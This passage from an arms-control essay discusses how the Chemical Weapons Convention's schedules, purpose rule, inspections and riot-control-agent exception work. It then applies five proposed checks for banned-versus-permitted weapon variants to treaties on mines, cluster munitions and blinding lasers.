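The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals for verification in three schedules. The drafters chose them by toxicity, history of use in war and commercial value, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, a summary by NACWC, India's national authority for the convention. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with little or no peaceful use, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for a model United Nations conference. A chemical's record as a weapon counts towards listing it there, but OPCW guidance (2019) shows that officials may also consider a high risk of future use.

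The schedules help inspectors decide where to look, and the purpose rule determines what is illegal. This division lets the schedules stay short enough to be useful. Chemists could get around a ban defined by a list by designing a substance just outside it, but with only a purpose rule, inspectors would have no obvious place to start among thousands of factories. Inspectors can also visit some plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals.

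The OPCW inspects declared sites, and it can also carry out a challenge inspection at a member's request and investigate alleged use. It sends samples to outside laboratories, which must keep passing proficiency tests to retain their status. To limit disclosure, the convention has a confidentiality annex that protects security information and business secrets, as NACWC's *Information About the Convention* explains.

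These rules only partly explain the restraint. People condemned poison long before the convention, and most armies can fight without gas. The rules also did not stop Bashar al-Assad from using poison gas against Syrians, who could not retaliate in kind. Scharre and Lamberth still count chemical weapons among the more successful bans, because most states do not use them. The convention is good evidence that governments can police a rule based on purpose when they can also check quantities, but weaker evidence that they could do so for a weapon they badly wanted.

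### Tear gas for police but not for armies

The convention also partially bans riot-control agents, such as tear gas and pepper spray. Members may not use them as a method of warfare, but their police may use them. The convention defines a riot-control agent as an unlisted chemical whose irritating or disabling effects disappear soon after exposure ends. Members must declare which ones they possess.

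A government may therefore use tear gas on its own citizens but not on enemy soldiers, which Scharre and Lamberth call perverse. Schelling's argument suggests a defence of the rule. Soldiers under a cloud of gas may not know what it is, and if armies could use some gases, each side would have to trust the other's choice. Banning all gas in war avoids that problem. It is less pressing for police, who rarely face a crowd that might retaliate with nerve agents.

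This line is weakest where policing turns into war. The Arms Control Association's *Perilous Paths* raises the concern that law enforcement, counterinsurgency and low-level conflict may be hard to separate. A government fighting rebels in a town could claim that its troops were restoring order. Inspecting the canisters would not resolve the dispute, because their legality depends on the situation in which they are used.

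The convention does not name incapacitating chemicals that act on the brain, although its purpose rule covers them. The Arms Control Association describes continuing debates within the OPCW about how to regulate both these chemicals and riot-control agents. Arms Control Law's *From irritant to tear-gas* credits the convention with ending the debate over whether some chemical weapons count as "non-lethal", but that may be true only of the treaty's text.

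### Five checks for a line between variants

The theories and the chemical convention suggest five things to check about any line between a banned variant and a permitted one:

1. **A visible marker.** Can someone tell the variants apart by looking at them or taking them to pieces? Schelling's case for obvious limits and Vaynman and Volpe's first variable both point to this check.
2. **A high cost of conversion.** How much time, money and skill does it take to turn the permitted variant into the banned one? A marker is of little use if a soldier can add or remove it in a minute.
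3. **A measure that tracks the harm.** Does the harm fall when people obey the rule? The 400-gram limit of 1868 fails this check.
4. **A way to verify.** Can other governments find out whether a state is complying, without learning secrets that it will not share?
5. **Low value in the banned variant.** How much does a state lose by giving it up, once it has used the permitted variants as substitutes? Dazzlers, for example, let soldiers obstruct an enemy's sight without permanently blinding him.

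The table applies these checks to four lines. For self-destructing mines, the line is the American one between non-persistent and persistent mines.

| Check | Anti-personnel mines | Self-destructing mines | Cluster munitions | Lasers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible marker | Mostly: the fuze or tripwire, but sensitive anti-vehicle fuzes are disputed | Partly: the timer is visible inside, its reliability is not | Yes: number and weight of submunitions | No: the designer's purpose |
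| High cost of conversion | No: a tripwire is enough for a Claymore | Partly: deliberate changes take work, but a double failure leaves a live mine | Yes: an army would need a different shell | No: a rangefinder can already blind |
| Measure tracks harm | Largely: it removes mines meant for people to set off | Partly: it cuts long-term danger, not danger in the first days | Largely: fewer submunitions mean a smaller area and fewer duds | Poorly: accidental and intended blindness are equally severe |
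| Way to verify | Partly: reports on destroyed stocks, but no routine inspections | Weak: even American agencies disputed the failure rate | Partly: easy to count, but no routine inspections | Very weak: the protocol has no inspections |
| Low value in banned variant | For many states, but not for Russia's neighbours since 2022 | Yes, for American forces | For most members, but not for several major powers | Apparently |

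The laser ban has held even though it does badly on four checks. Whether that is due more to its early timing or to a lack of military interest, a ban that would be very hard to enforce can evidently last if the weapon has little value. The cluster munitions convention has the clearest line of the four bans, yet the United States, Russia and China never joined. A clear line makes a ban easier to keep, but it does little to persuade a government that wants the weapon to join.

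The value of a weapon can change, as it did with anti-personnel mines. A tripwire was as visible and as cheap in 2025 as in 1997, but the five departing states had come to see Russia as a greater threat, and a clear definition was not enough to keep them in the treaty.

The American distinction between persistent and short-lived mines has lasted through several changes of president because the armed forces gave up little by renouncing persistent ones. Every mine in the operational inventory already had a timer and a battery to limit its life. Presidents disagreed about whether short-lived mines were acceptable, and testing whether a mine was short-lived could not settle that question.

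Four cases are too few to show how much each check matters. All four are rules that governments adopted, so they leave out failed negotiations, such as the CCW's talks on a weaker cluster munitions protocol. But the checks suggest how each ban might fail if the banned variant became more valuable. A member that secretly returned to cluster munitions would need shells, which a defector could photograph and an investigator could count after an attack. A government that wanted a blinding laser could build one and say it was for jamming gun sights. Critics would then have to prove what the designers intended.
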